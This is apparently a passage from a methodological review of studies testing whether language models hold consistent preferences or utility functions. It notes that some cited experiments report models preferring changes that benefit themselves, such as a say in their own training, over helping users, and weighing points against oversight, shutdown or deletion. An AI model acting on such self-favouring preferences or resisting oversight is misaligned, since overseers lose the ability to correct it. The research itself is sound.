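Every model was most consistent in the neutral setting, and Claude was much less consistent when writing for Reddit. Position bias may vary with the setting, but weaker preferences or noisier answers would have the same effect. Checking whether the models chose the first or second option in each inconsistent pair would help to distinguish these explanations. Position bias would make them choose one position in most of those pairs, while chance would split the pairs evenly between the two positions.

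### What the significance test detects

To compare settings, Trhlik and colleagues used the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test, which can detect a shift that is too small to see in any one pair of countries but recurs across many. The test starts with a two-by-two table for each pair, with the settings as rows and the countries as columns. Suppose Brazil wins 8 of 16 choices against France in the neutral setting and 12 of 16 in the vlog. That makes 20 wins, so if the setting made no difference, we would expect 10 in the vlog. The excess of 2 could easily be chance, since the standard deviation is 1.4.

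The test adds up the excesses from all the pairs and compares the total with its standard deviation. With four pairs like this one, the total would be 8 and its standard deviation 2.8, and chance would produce a total that far from zero less than 1% of the time. A pair in which the same country wins every choice contributes nothing. The sign of each excess depends on which country's wins the analyst counts, so real shifts in opposite directions can cancel out.

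Of 300 tests, one for each combination of model, question and pair of settings, 111 (37%) were significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about 15. The share was 40% for the opinion questions and 31% for the other two. A position bias common to all options is unlikely to be the cause, because every choice in the data had stayed the same when the order of the options was reversed.

However, the 37% counts detectable shifts and doesn't measure how much of a ranking changed. On life expectancy, Claude's answers differed significantly between six of the ten pairs of settings. Yet Trhlik and colleagues pooled its consistent answers over all the settings and found that the same country won every time in 104 of the 105 pairs of countries. Those 104 pairs add nothing to the test, so all six significant differences must come from the remaining pair, the United States and Saudi Arabia.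 On democracy, eight of the ten tests were significant, although the same country won every time in 94 of the 105 pairs.

A second analysis ranked the countries in each of the 20 repeats and compared the ranks between settings. After correcting for the number of tests, 76.7% of country-question combinations shifted in rank between at least one pair of settings. Some of these shifts could reflect noise. If a setting only made the answers more erratic, a country that had always ranked first would sometimes come second or third, and the test could count this as a shift even though the country was still the favorite.

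Noise doesn't explain the direction of the shifts so easily. On opinion questions, Mistral, Qwen and Claude tended to favor countries in the Global South (roughly, developing countries) over those in the Global North. Extra noise would have pulled their preferences back towards zero, but all five models leaned further towards the South in the vlog than they did on average.

Claude had the highest number of significant tests, 33 out of 60, and the smaller Llama had the lowest, 15. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to the setting grows with capability. But Claude also gave the most consistent answers, which makes a shift of any given size easier to detect.

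### Rewording, temperature and option order

Trhlik and colleagues checked whether any change to the prompt would have moved the answers this much. They repeated the country experiment on the larger Llama with reworded instructions, such as "composing" a Reddit post instead of "writing" one. They also varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is.

| What changed | Significant tests |
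|---|---|
| The writing task | 22 of 60 (37%) |
| The wording | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| The temperature | 8 of 150 (5%) |

Temperature made no more difference than chance would. If the tests were independent, chance would also produce three or more significant results out of 30 about 19% of the time. Rewording had more of an effect when ranks were compared, with shifts in 8.9% of cases, against 35.6% between writing tasks. This is good evidence that the task matters more than that particular rewording, though other rewordings might matter more. Buchanan and Foster found that changing a few words could greatly alter a model's position bias.

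Trhlik and colleagues also list option order among the things that matter less than the setting, but they didn't compare the two in this way. Before measuring the effect of the setting, their main test discards every choice that changed with the order, so it can't show which effect is larger. About 18% of the larger Llama's pairs of answers failed the order check, some presumably by chance. A fair comparison would keep all the answers and run the same test with the two orders as the rows of each table.

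The larger Llama's results are another example of why the number of significant tests is a poor measure of how large the shifts are. When the model answered without reasoning, 41 of the 60 tests were significant, compared with 22 when it reasoned first. But the shift towards the Global South between the neutral setting and the vlog was only about half as large, at 0.97 places in the ranking instead of 2.01. The answers were also more consistent across the two option orders, which made smaller shifts easier to detect.

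### Utilities for 50 outcomes

The second experiment used 50 of the outcomes on Mazeika and colleagues' list, ranging from owing someone $1 to a nuclear war. In every setting, each language model compared all 1,225 pairs ten times in each order, and Trhlik and colleagues fitted Thurstone's model to the choices.

The overall ranking was very stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between two settings, where 1 would mean identical rankings. However, a high correlation is easy to achieve when the list includes both nuclear war and a cure for Alzheimer's disease, because an ordinary change of setting is unlikely to swap them. 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of settings, but each outcome had ten pairs in which it could move, and when one outcome rises ten places, the ten it passes each fall by one. When each outcome in each pair of settings is counted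 separately, 21.9% of the differences were significant, and the average difference was 2.5 places out of 50.

The amount of movement varied with the option topic.

| Option topic | Number of outcomes | Average change in rank | Significant changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals saved from death | 9 | 3.1 places | 34% |
| Human life in seven regions | 14 | 2.9 places | 24% |
| The model's own survival and values | 4 | 2.7 places | 22% |
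| Powers gained by AI systems | 6 | 2.7 places | 19% |
| Money | 11 | 2.1 places | 20% |
| World events | 6 | 1.4 places | 7% |

Trhlik and colleagues conclude that preferences are least stable where they have the weakest objective grounding. The spacing of the outcomes could also explain much of the pattern. The 14 outcomes about human life are one death averted and one healthy year of life added in each of seven regions. If a model values these almost equally, a slight change will reorder them. World events are much further apart in utility, and the researchers acknowledge that their selection left few in the middle. Testing whether the topic itself matters would require outcomes with similar utility gaps in every topic.

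Some of the changes are still hard to reconcile with a single utility ordering. In the school essay, Claude ranked preventing an AI system from copying and modifying itself above preventing one death for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions in the vlog and for none in the other three settings. If these differences are more than noise, no single ranking fits all five settings, though a partial ranking would keep most of the broad order.

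### How much exchange rates vary

Trhlik and colleagues calculated an exchange rate for each pair of outcomes in each of the five settings by dividing one fitted utility by the other. They then divided each pair's largest rate by its smallest. The median ratio for each model ranged from 1.69 for the smaller Llama to 3.68 for Claude, with an average of 2.47 across the models.

This number would be above 1 even if the setting had no effect, because five noisy estimates of the same quantity will differ. If every utility had an independent random error of about 10%, the largest estimate would typically be about 1.4 times the smallest. Errors of 20% would raise this ratio to 1.9, and errors of 28% to about 2.5. Running the neutral setting five times would show how much of the spread is noise, but Trhlik and colleagues report no such baseline for exchange rates.

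Noise may not explain all of it. Each outcome appears in 980 choices per setting, so the error is probably well below 28% for outcomes far from zero. When Qwen answered without reasoning, the median spread was 1.36, and noise in that version can hardly have contributed more than this. With reasoning, Qwen's median spread was 2.33. (The published comparison sets 1.36 against 2.47, the average for all five models.) Reasoning could have strengthened the effect of the setting, added noise, or both.

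The choice of zero is a bigger problem. Trhlik and colleagues measure every utility as a distance from the outcome "no change", which they fix at 0. If an outcome's utility falls from 0.2 to 0.1, every ratio with that utility in the denominator doubles, although the utility has barely changed. This probably explains why the spread exceeds 155 for the most extreme 5% of Mistral's pairs.

How much the model likes "no change" also affects every ratio. Two outcomes with utilities of 4 and 2 have a ratio of 2. If the model comes to like "no change" less by 2 units, the utilities become 6 and 4 and the ratio falls to 1.5, though the gap is still 2. Something like this may have happened with Mistral, which strongly disfavored "no change" when writing for Reddit.

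A ratio of utilities also differs from an exchange rate in the earlier sense, the quantity of one good that is worth as much as another. Trhlik and colleagues compared a human life with $1 million and $100 million, found that the ratio varied about 1.9-fold, and concluded that the monetary equivalent of a life can nearly double. That conclusion holds only if utility is proportional to money. Suppose instead that utility rises with the logarithm of the amount, from 1 for $1 million to 2 for $100 million. A life with a utility of 1.5 is then worth $10 million, and one with a utility of 1.8 about $40 million. The ratio of the life's utility to that of $1 million has risen by a fifth, but the monetary equivalent has quadrupled. The true variation in such equivalents could therefore be larger or smaller than the published figures.

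The project's website, also titled *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, labels the exchange-rate result both as a ratio of utilities and as the exponential of their difference. These are different quantities, and only the ratio depends on where the utility scale's zero is set.

### Whose preference a Reddit post expresses

A model writing a Reddit post might choose Brazil because it prefers Brazil, because it predicts that the writer of such a post would, or because it thinks the user wants that answer. Trhlik and colleagues avoided telling the models to play a character, but the vlog setting comes close, since the model has to speak as the person who will deliver the script. In the Reddit setting, Claude ranked debts higher and looked more favorably on a housing crash in the United States. It seems more likely that Claude was imitating the forum than that its own attitude to debt had changed.

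Trhlik and colleagues concede that they can't distinguish a change in the model's preferences from a change in what it infers about the user's expectations, but they argue that choices depend on the setting in either case. That is a good answer for anyone who wants to predict how a model will behave in use. It is less satisfactory as evidence against a single utility ordering, because choosing what to argue for in a Reddit post is different from choosing what should happen. A model could rank states of the world in one fixed order and still write different posts about them.

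Researchers could investigate this by asking the model, in the neutral setting, which option a typical Reddit post would favor. If those predictions matched its choices in the Reddit setting, imitation would be enough to explain the shift. Researchers could also let the model finish the post and then ask which option the model itself prefers, although the post might influence that answer.

### Who asks, and how

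Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), which describes tests of the model, includes two experiments on framing that don't involve writing for an audience. In the first, Anthropic showed the model pairs of tasks from a set of 3,600 and had it complete the one it preferred in each pair. Anthropic then converted the choices into Elo ratings, which come from chess and resemble Bradley–Terry utilities.

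Anthropic then changed the framing. In one version the model didn't have to complete the task it chose, and in another it was told that other AI agents would do the leftover tasks. Two more versions asked which task seemed most enjoyable or most engaging. Correlations between ratings under different framings ranged from 0.73 to 0.89. When the question was which task seemed most helpful, the correlation with the model's ordinary preferences was only 0.48. That drop isn't evidence of an unstable preference, since people can think one job more useful and want to do another. The other correlations are harder to interpret without knowing how closely two runs with the same framing would agree.

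The second experiment offered the model a choice between a change that would benefit it and a situation where it gave a user minor help, such as saving them a few hours. The model had suggested the changes, such as having a say in its own training. Anthropic asked the question plainly, then with an opening line saying it came from the company's model welfare team, and then with a note that models may undervalue their own welfare because of their training. The table shows how often three models chose the change.

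| Model | Plain question | From the welfare team | With the note about training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59% | 83% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 80% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 45% | 57% |

(Anthropic gives Mythos Preview's figure for the welfare team as 83% in one passage and 91% in another. The table follows the order of the other two models, which suggests that the second passage swapped the last two figures.)

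Anthropic also asked each question 30 times with different wordings and option orders. Mythos Preview's answers differed from its majority answer only 8% of the time. Answers can therefore be consistent across wordings and orders and still shift by more than 20 percentage points when the model is told who is asking. For Opus, the overall majority reversed. These percentages combine many pairs, so they don't show which preferences reversed.

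The framing may also have changed what the options meant. A model that believes it is talking to the welfare team might reasonably expect its answer to have consequences. The note about training gives the model a reason to revise its answer, so a shift after reading it could reflect persuasion, pressure or an irrelevant effect of framing.

### Ratings, choices and free text

The setting also includes the answer format. In a small, informal experiment with 12 tasks, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 either answered freely or had to return a choice in a fixed format. Each task ranked above "do nothing" in both formats or below it in both, but the strength of the preference sometimes differed considerably between formats. When they could answer freely, both models often refused to choose between two tasks they disliked.

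*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger comparison, covering 5,144 situations and 35 configurations. Each configuration is a model with fixed software and prompt settings. The models rated possible responses one at a time, chose between them in both orders, and wrote their own answers to the same situations. Many configurations, especially those using models not trained to follow instructions, gave too few usable answers to analyze.

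In the 17 configurations with usable ratings and choices, the models tended to choose the response they had rated higher. The median rate was about 73%, counting tied ratings as half. In ten configurations, the result met all the preset standards, including consistency across the four sources of situations. Ratings and choices could still differ sharply in individual cases. In one, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice, but a different response won all eight of its comparisons. The model's own answer then concentrated on safety and legal options.

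Position affected the choices in all 18 configurations with enough data to test it, but the effect was usually small. The median configuration chose option A about 52% of the time, and the most extreme about 66%. Ten configurations leaned towards A and eight away from it.

Chetvergov and colleagues also used software to infer how much weight each kind of answer gave to ten basic values from a well-known psychological theory. The typical rank correlation was 0.73 between ratings and choices, 0.50 between choices and free text, and 0.43 between ratings and free text. The software may account for part of the weaker agreement with free text. Ratings and choices use the same prewritten responses, so a mistake in scoring a response affects both profiles alike, but scoring each free answer can introduce new mistakes. Different scoring methods sometimes disagreed widely about the same text. No configuration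 met the standard the researchers had set for claiming that two kinds of answer share one profile of values.

Chetvergov and colleagues had models choose between their own earlier free-form answers and the prewritten responses. The models strongly preferred their own answers in all 17 eligible configurations, even with the options shown in both orders. This could reflect stable values, but it could also reflect a preference for their own style or for answers that fit the situation more closely.

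Nair and Wang (2026), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared short answers with long ones in five small, older models. The values they inferred from short answers correlated only weakly with those from long answers. The correlation was about as weak between long answers with different numbers of arguments, so the difference between short and long answers can't be the whole explanation. Either the number of arguments changes which values a model expresses, or the measure is too noisy to give the same result twice. Repeated runs at one length could show whether it is that noisy.

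## Language models: tests of a single utility function

A model whose choices change with the setting might still follow one utility function as long as the setting stays the same. Some researchers have tested this by checking how well a fitted ranking predicts new choices, and others have looked for specific inconsistencies.

### Predicting choices within a topic

The strongest support for a single utility function comes from *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026), which applied the method of Mazeika and colleagues to seven models and four option topics. In three topics, each option was a number of lives saved, such as 1,000 Buddhists, 60 people from Kenya or 60 giant pandas, and in the fourth the options were political policies.

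For each topic, they set aside 5% of the possible pairs and fitted Thurstone's model to choices on a sample of the remaining pairs, showing each pair in both orders. Across 28 fits, one for each combination of model and topic, the fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of choices on the set-aside pairs on average, and 88.9% in the worst case.

| Option topic | Number of outcomes | Average accuracy |
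|---|---|---|
| Religions | 168 | 98.6% |
| Animal species | 156 | 93.7% |
| Countries | 150 | 93.4% |
| Political policies | 136 | 92.1% |

The number saved probably made choices on the first three topics easier to predict. Within each religion, species or country, the fitted utility rose almost perfectly with that number. When the topic was religion, every model's three highest-ranked outcomes saved 1,000 people, and its three lowest-ranked saved one. A model that chose only by the number saved would be predictable even without a consistent ranking of religions. The 92.1% for policies is more impressive because policies have no such scale.

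None of this shows that the four topics share one scale, because Zhou and Ackerman fitted each topic separately. The four lists contain 610 outcomes, which make 185,745 pairs. Three quarters of those pairs cross topics, such as a policy and a number of pandas, and the models never had to choose between the outcomes in them. Mazeika and colleagues mixed topics in one list, so their results are more relevant to whether topics share a scale.

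### Offering a preferred outcome as an incentive

Zhou and Ackerman also tested whether the models would work harder for outcomes they preferred. The models wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical incidents, and translated Chinese passages into English. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking for the topic, and in the other from the bottom third. Three other language models compared the two pieces in both orders, without seeing what the sponsor had promised.

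The judges called more than half of the 8,400 pairs a tie. The table shows the results for the other pairs, along with three comparisons that tested whether the prompt could affect quality at all.

| First prompt | Second prompt | Wins for the first |
|---|---|---|
| Offers a preferred outcome | Offers a less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to do its best | Doesn't | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% |
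| Offers a harmful outcome | Offers no outcome | 40.5% |

Preferred outcomes made no significant difference for any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while urging the model to do its best helped in 25. The 95% confidence interval for the first row runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so a small average effect remains possible. But larger gaps in utility didn't reliably produce larger differences in quality, and letting the models reason before writing essays didn't help either.

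This result doesn't count against a single utility ordering, because an ordering describes which outcomes a model chooses, not how hard it works for them. The models may have tried equally hard whatever was at stake, or they may not have believed in the sponsor. They didn't ignore the sponsor entirely, since they wrote worse when the outcome was harmful. But Zhou and Ackerman picked harmful outcomes that training had probably taught the models to avoid, so the worse writing may reflect that training rather than the fitted utilities.

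Zhou and Ackerman conclude that these methods don't reveal desires that motivate a model, and that seemingly misaligned preferences are therefore not necessarily a safety concern. Translation quality is a narrow test of that conclusion. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Preferences may therefore matter when a model recommends something, even if they don't affect its effort.

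### Making one option better

Ajayi and colleagues tested whether preferences extend to improved versions of an option. They took 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, forming a seven-step ladder. A ladder about hens, for instance, might run from a crowded cage to an open pasture. GPT-5.5 checked the order of the steps, and the researchers dropped 46 ladders that failed their checks.

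They then compared every step with the same 30 statements, asking about each pair ten times in each order. This produced 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the model chose each of a ladder's seven steps over one statement. If the model finds better versions more attractive, the curve should never fall, and Ajayi and colleagues call such a curve strictly monotone. The table shows the share of strictly monotone curves for the six models they tested both with and without reasoning.

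| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The average rate across all 16 configurations was 59.5%. Reasoning raised the rate in five of the six models and lowered it in GLM-4.5. The full GPT-5.4 did worse than the Mini version both with and without reasoning, which Ajayi and colleagues treat as evidence against the claim that coherence grows with scale.

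These rates are hard to interpret without knowing how often chance alone would make a curve fall. Ajayi and colleagues illustrate a coherent curve with win rates of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90%. If those were a respondent's true chances of choosing each step, and each of the 20 answers were an independent draw, the observed curve would be strictly monotone only 40% of the time. A more decisive respondent could pass less often. With true chances of 2% on the first three steps, 50% on the fourth and 98% on the last three, only 29% of curves would pass, because one stray answer on a flat stretch is often enough to cause a fall.

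The answers were probably less noisy than this, because the researchers set the temperature to 0, which makes a model's answers to the same prompt nearly identical. If they were exactly identical, the 20 trials would amount to two answers, one for each order, and every fall would be a real inconsistency. Sampling noise could therefore explain anywhere from none of the failures to most of them. Running the experiment twice would settle this by showing whether the same curves fell in the same places.

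The looser measures are much more favorable.

- Statistically reliable trends appeared in 77% of curves.
- A curve that only rises or only falls fitted the data closely, with an average R² of 0.93 (a perfect fit would score 1).
- Knowing the step helped to predict choices in new pairs for 95% of ladders.

The models also chose the better step about 97% of the time when they compared two steps of the same ladder directly, so they were responding to the improvements. Most of the falls must therefore have been small or confined to part of a curve.

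A high rate of strictly monotone curves isn't always strong evidence of coherence. With reasoning, 80.1% of Claude Opus 4.6's curves were strictly monotone, but only 58.0% showed a reliable trend, so at least 22% were monotone without one. A model that chooses the same option at every step passes the monotonicity test automatically. Its preferences may be coherent, but the curve is a weak test of them. In all three GPT-5.4 models, reasoning reduced the share of curves with a reliable trend by 9 to 12 points, so some of the gain in monotonicity from reasoning may have come from curves that became flat.

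A fall in the win rate does not always mean that the model's preferences form a cycle. Suppose the model prefers step 5 to step 4, but the hens beat $1,000 in 90% of choices at step 4 and only 80% at step 5. This violates strong stochastic transitivity, but there would be a cycle only if the money won the majority at step 5. Counting such cases separately would give a better estimate of how often improving an option reverses a choice.

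The results also varied by topic. Without reasoning, 68% of curves about life and species were strictly monotone, compared with 40% for religion and 38% for personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that training data contain more disagreement about religion and freedom, and argue that simple noise would affect all topics equally. But noise causes more falls in a curve when the steps are close together or the choices are evenly split, and topics may differ in both respects. The samples were also tiny, with four ladders about life and species, three about personal freedom and one about religion.

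### One noisy ordering or several orderings

Chawla and colleagues tested whether inconsistent choices could come from one ordering with random noise. Seven open-weight models answered four kinds of question: which of two jokes is funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two American cities is larger, and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items. The researchers used the controls for order, wording and labels described earlier.

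The test measures how far choices fall short of strong stochastic transitivity. If x beats y 70% of the time and y beats z 80% of the time, but x beats z only 65% of the time, the shortfall is 15 points. Chance will produce some shortfalls even in a coherent respondent, so Chawla and colleagues estimated how many to expect:

1. They scored each item by its average win rate against all the others.
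2. They fitted a curve that predicts the winner of a pair from the difference between the two scores. The curve could take any shape as long as a larger difference never lowered the higher-scoring item's chance of winning.
3. They generated 1,000 artificial sets of answers from that curve and compared the average shortfall in those sets with the real one.

The test was repeated separately for each order of each wording to rule out effects of order and wording. The shortfall was significantly larger than expected every time, but the size of the excess varied widely. It was typically about nine percentage points for OLMo 3 (7B) on the runaway car and 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 (35B) on cities.

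Chawla and colleagues' test assumes that the noise has the same distribution for every item, so they go too far in saying that no single utility, however noisy, can explain these results. As shown earlier, unequal noise can violate the strong form, and the version of Thurstone's model that Mazeika and colleagues used allows for unequal noise.

Unequal noise is especially plausible on factual questions, where a model may have learned much more about some cities than others. In the analysis of DeepSeek-R1 (14B), Denver ranked third in some of the inferred orderings and 41st in the one with the most weight. If Denver were third 41% of the time and 41st otherwise, and the other cities stayed in the same order, the fifth city would always beat the tenth, and the tenth would beat Denver 59% of the time. The fifth would also beat Denver only 59% of the time, so uncertainty about Denver alone would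 violate the strong form, which requires the fifth to beat Denver every time.

It could not cause a cycle, though, because if Denver beat the tenth city in most choices, it would also beat every city below the tenth in most choices. Independent, normally distributed noise cannot cause a cycle either, as noted earlier. Cycles are therefore much better evidence against a single utility function than violations of the strong form are.

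Chawla and colleagues give one example of cyclic preferences. GPT-OSS (20B) chose to hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. But the researchers don't say how many of the 19,600 triads formed cycles or how many they would expect by chance, so this example is weak evidence that the model's preferences are often cyclic.

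### How many orderings?

The explanation Chawla and colleagues prefer is that a model has several coherent orderings and uses one of them for each answer. Their mixture model works in three steps. It first draws an ordering k with probability w(k). With probability a(k), it then ignores the options and tosses a coin. Otherwise it chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, using that ordering's utilities. The chance of choosing x over y is therefore

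P(x over y) = Σ w(k) · { a(k)/2 + [1 − a(k)] · σ(u(x, k) − u(y, k)) }

where the sum runs over the orderings, up to a maximum of five, and σ turns log-odds into a probability as before. To count the orderings, the researchers use a measure that takes account of their weights. Two orderings used equally often count as 2, but if one is used 90% of the time, they count as only about 1.4.

| Model | Runaway car | Half-lives | Jokes | Cities |
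|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B) | 4.9 | 4.1 | 1.6* | 3.0 |
| GPT-OSS (20B) | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 (7B) | 2.4 | 1.0 | 3.5* | 4.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 (14B) | 2.8* | 4.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 (35B) | 2.9 | 3.0* | 1.0 | 1.1 |

Asterisks mark fits whose estimates did not converge properly. Some of the highest figures are also doubtful because they are close to the maximum of five, and tests on artificial data recovered the orderings less accurately when there were five.

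The number of orderings needed to describe a model's choices does not differ clearly between questions of value and questions of fact. Gemma 4's choices require one ordering for the moral dilemmas and three for jokes, while OLMo's require almost five for cities and only one for half-lives. Chawla and colleagues suggest that multiple orderings reflect competing values on moral questions and persistent confusion about particular items on factual ones. Such confusion is hard to distinguish from noise that varies between items, since a city that ranks third in one ordering and 41st in another is one whose size the model is very uncertain about.

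Several orderings can't fully explain the violations. For half-lives, the mixture model needed only one ordering for OLMo but about four for DeepSeek. Yet OLMo's excess shortfall was typically 7.7 percentage points, while DeepSeek's was only 2.1.

Some of the orderings might also reflect differences between wordings. The researchers repeated the transitivity test within each wording, but they fitted the mixture to answers pooled over all of them. On the joke task, two of the four wordings described the model as a comedian. If the model ranked jokes differently in that role, the fitted mixture could contain two orderings even if the model used only one under each wording.

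Chawla and colleagues held out a fifth of the pairs at a time and found that the mixture model usually predicted them at least as well as a single ordering did, with the largest gains on the runaway car and half-lives. But they compared it only with single orderings that had the same noise for every item. The next step is to test a single ordering in which some items are noisier than others. If it predicted the held-out pairs equally well, there would be little reason to assume several orderings.

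Researchers could also test the mixture model by checking whether the three shares in a cycle sum to more than 2, the limit given earlier. A well-replicated cycle above that limit would rule out both a single ordering and a mixture of orderings.

### Whether the dollar amounts agree

A model can rank options consistently even if the sizes of the utility gaps between them are inconsistent. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested the gaps by asking six models for amounts of money instead of forced choices. The models read a description of a traveler's or renter's preferences and judged what that person would pay, so the answers concern that person's preferences rather than the models' own.

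In one kind of question, the model estimated the most the person would pay for an item, such as a flight. In the other, it was given two items with their prices and estimated how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them. Suppose the model's estimates of the most the person would pay are $450 for a flight listed at $300 and $500 for one listed at $400. The person gains $150 from the first flight and $100 from the second, so the price of the second should have to fall by $50. An answer of $20 would be inconsistent with those estimates, although it would still favor the first flight.

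Ford and colleagues gave each item the dollar value that best fitted all the answers, then tested whether the remaining errors were larger than chance would explain. They did this for nine groups of questions, which covered flights, apartments and hotels, with three descriptions of preferences for each. The errors were larger than chance would explain in all nine groups for five of the six models, and in four groups for Qwen 3.6 (27B).

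| Model | Typical error, flights | Typical error, apartments | Typical error, hotels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 (27B) | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% |

The percentages are relative to the listed prices. Qwen had the largest error on hotels but failed the fewest tests, probably because its answers varied more from one attempt to the next, which makes a real inconsistency harder to detect. The hotel questions used only three rooms at three prices each, while the other topics had about 20 items, so the fits aren't directly comparable, and the difference between hotels and the other topics is not good evidence that topic has an effect.

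Most of the disagreement was between the two kinds of question. Depending on the model, the stated price change differed significantly from the one implied by the maximum prices in 42% to 88% of 48 comparisons, but the answers clearly favored opposite options in only 2% to 13%.

Ford and colleagues also tested whether answers to the same kind of question add up. If a second flight is worth $30 more than a first, and a third is worth $20 more than the second, the third should be worth $50 more than the first. The direct answer comparing the first and third options differed significantly from the sum of the other two answers in 6% to 69% of cases, but clearly favored the opposite option in at most 4%.

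Order could explain part of this second result, because the model was asked about each pair in only one direction. If the model always leaned $5 towards the first offer, the direct answer would include that lean once and a sum of two answers would include it twice, so they would differ by $5. With eight steps the difference would be $35. The errors were in fact larger on average with eight or 16 steps than with two, but this came from an extra test with only four sequences. Asking each question in both directions and averaging the two estimates would remove such a lean.

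The global test also assumes that a dollar is always worth the same to the person. This is reasonable for small price differences, but less so for someone who can barely afford the rent. Such a person could have a coherent ranking of apartments and prices and still fail the test.

### Giving up points to avoid a penalty

In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) used a game to test whether models trade one thing for another consistently. A model had to choose 1, 2 or 3, and received that many points. It was told to maximize its points, but also that choosing 3 would bring a penalty. Five versions of the game used different penalties: less computing capacity, restricted capabilities, more human oversight, shutdown and deletion. A sixth version rewarded choosing 2 with free time for the model to use as it liked. Each penalty or reward had 11 levels, from none to the most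 severe or generous, and eight models answered 50 times at every level.

Six themes and eight models make 48 combinations. In 23 of them, the level significantly affected how often the model chose 3. Mikaelson and colleagues then sorted the combinations by the size, smoothness and significance of the change, and classified five as showing meaningful coherence, 17 as showing weak trade-offs and 26 as showing no trade-off.

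A model in the "no trade-off" group may still have a utility function. In five of the six themes, Claude Opus 4.1 showed no trade-off and kept choosing 3 in most or all cases. In the sixth, it gave up the extra point as soon as there was any risk of deletion. A respondent with a single ordering would behave this way if it valued a point more than it disliked most penalties, but less than it disliked deletion. It would not have faced a hard choice in the other five themes. However, 3 was always the last option and always earned the most points, so the results could also come from a habit of choosing 3.

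The standard for a coherent trade-off is also demanding, because the share of choices for 3 had to move in only one direction over all 11 levels. GPT-4o's choices about oversight did not meet this standard, although the share changed by 82 percentage points over the range. According to the fitted curve, its chance of choosing 3 falls steadily from about 98% with no oversight to 18% at the highest level. Even if that curve were exactly right and each answer were an independent draw, with 50 answers per level the observed share would rise at least once, and so fail the standard, about four-fifths of the time.

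The levels at which models gave up the extra point varied with the theme.

| Model | Deletion | Less computing capacity | Restricted capabilities | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.9 | 2.3 | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.1 | 6.6 | 5.2 | 8.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.4 | 4.6 | 3.8 |

These differences don't count against a single utility function either, because level 4 of oversight need not be as bad as level 4 of deletion. Each figure shows how severe a penalty must be to outweigh a point, so penalties from different themes can be compared through points. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, would give up a point to avoid level 3 of reduced computing capacity but not to avoid level 3 of deletion. If one utility function governs both choices, the model should prefer level 3 of deletion when it has to accept one of the two. Mikaelson and colleagues compared each penalty only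 with points, so they couldn't check predictions like this.

### What each test demands

These tests set very different standards, and a respondent with one fixed ordering could fail any of them.

| Test | What has to hold | Why a single ordering might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting new choices | The ranking picks the right winner in most pairs | Many options are almost tied |
| Ladders | A better version never wins less often | A few answers vary by chance |
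| Strong stochastic transitivity | An option's advantage never shrinks against a lower-ranked rival | Some options are noisier than others |
| Dollar amounts | The gaps agree however the question is asked | A dollar isn't always worth the same |
| Points and penalties | Choices shift steadily as the penalty grows | No penalty is bad enough to outweigh a point |

The Denver example shows how one respondent can pass the first test and fail the third. If Denver is 41st in most answers and third in the rest, a ranking that puts it 41st correctly predicts the majority winner in all 1,225 pairs of cities. Yet 703 triads, all involving Denver, violate the strong form of transitivity, though none forms a cycle.

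High accuracy doesn't rule out cycles either. Suppose a ranking picks the majority winner in 94.4% of pairs, the average that Zhou and Ackerman found, and its errors are scattered at random. The chance that three options form a cycle is then 0.056 × 0.944, or about 5%. With 150 options, that is about 29,000 cycles among 551,300 triads. In practice most errors probably involve nearly tied options, so the cycles would be concentrated there and would matter less, though the accuracy figure alone can't show this.

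Overall accuracy doesn't show whether a single utility function predicts choices across topics as well as it predicts choices within them. Suppose it predicts 94% of choices between options on the same topic but only 70% of choices between options on different topics. If a tenth of the test pairs cross topics, the overall accuracy will still be about 92%.
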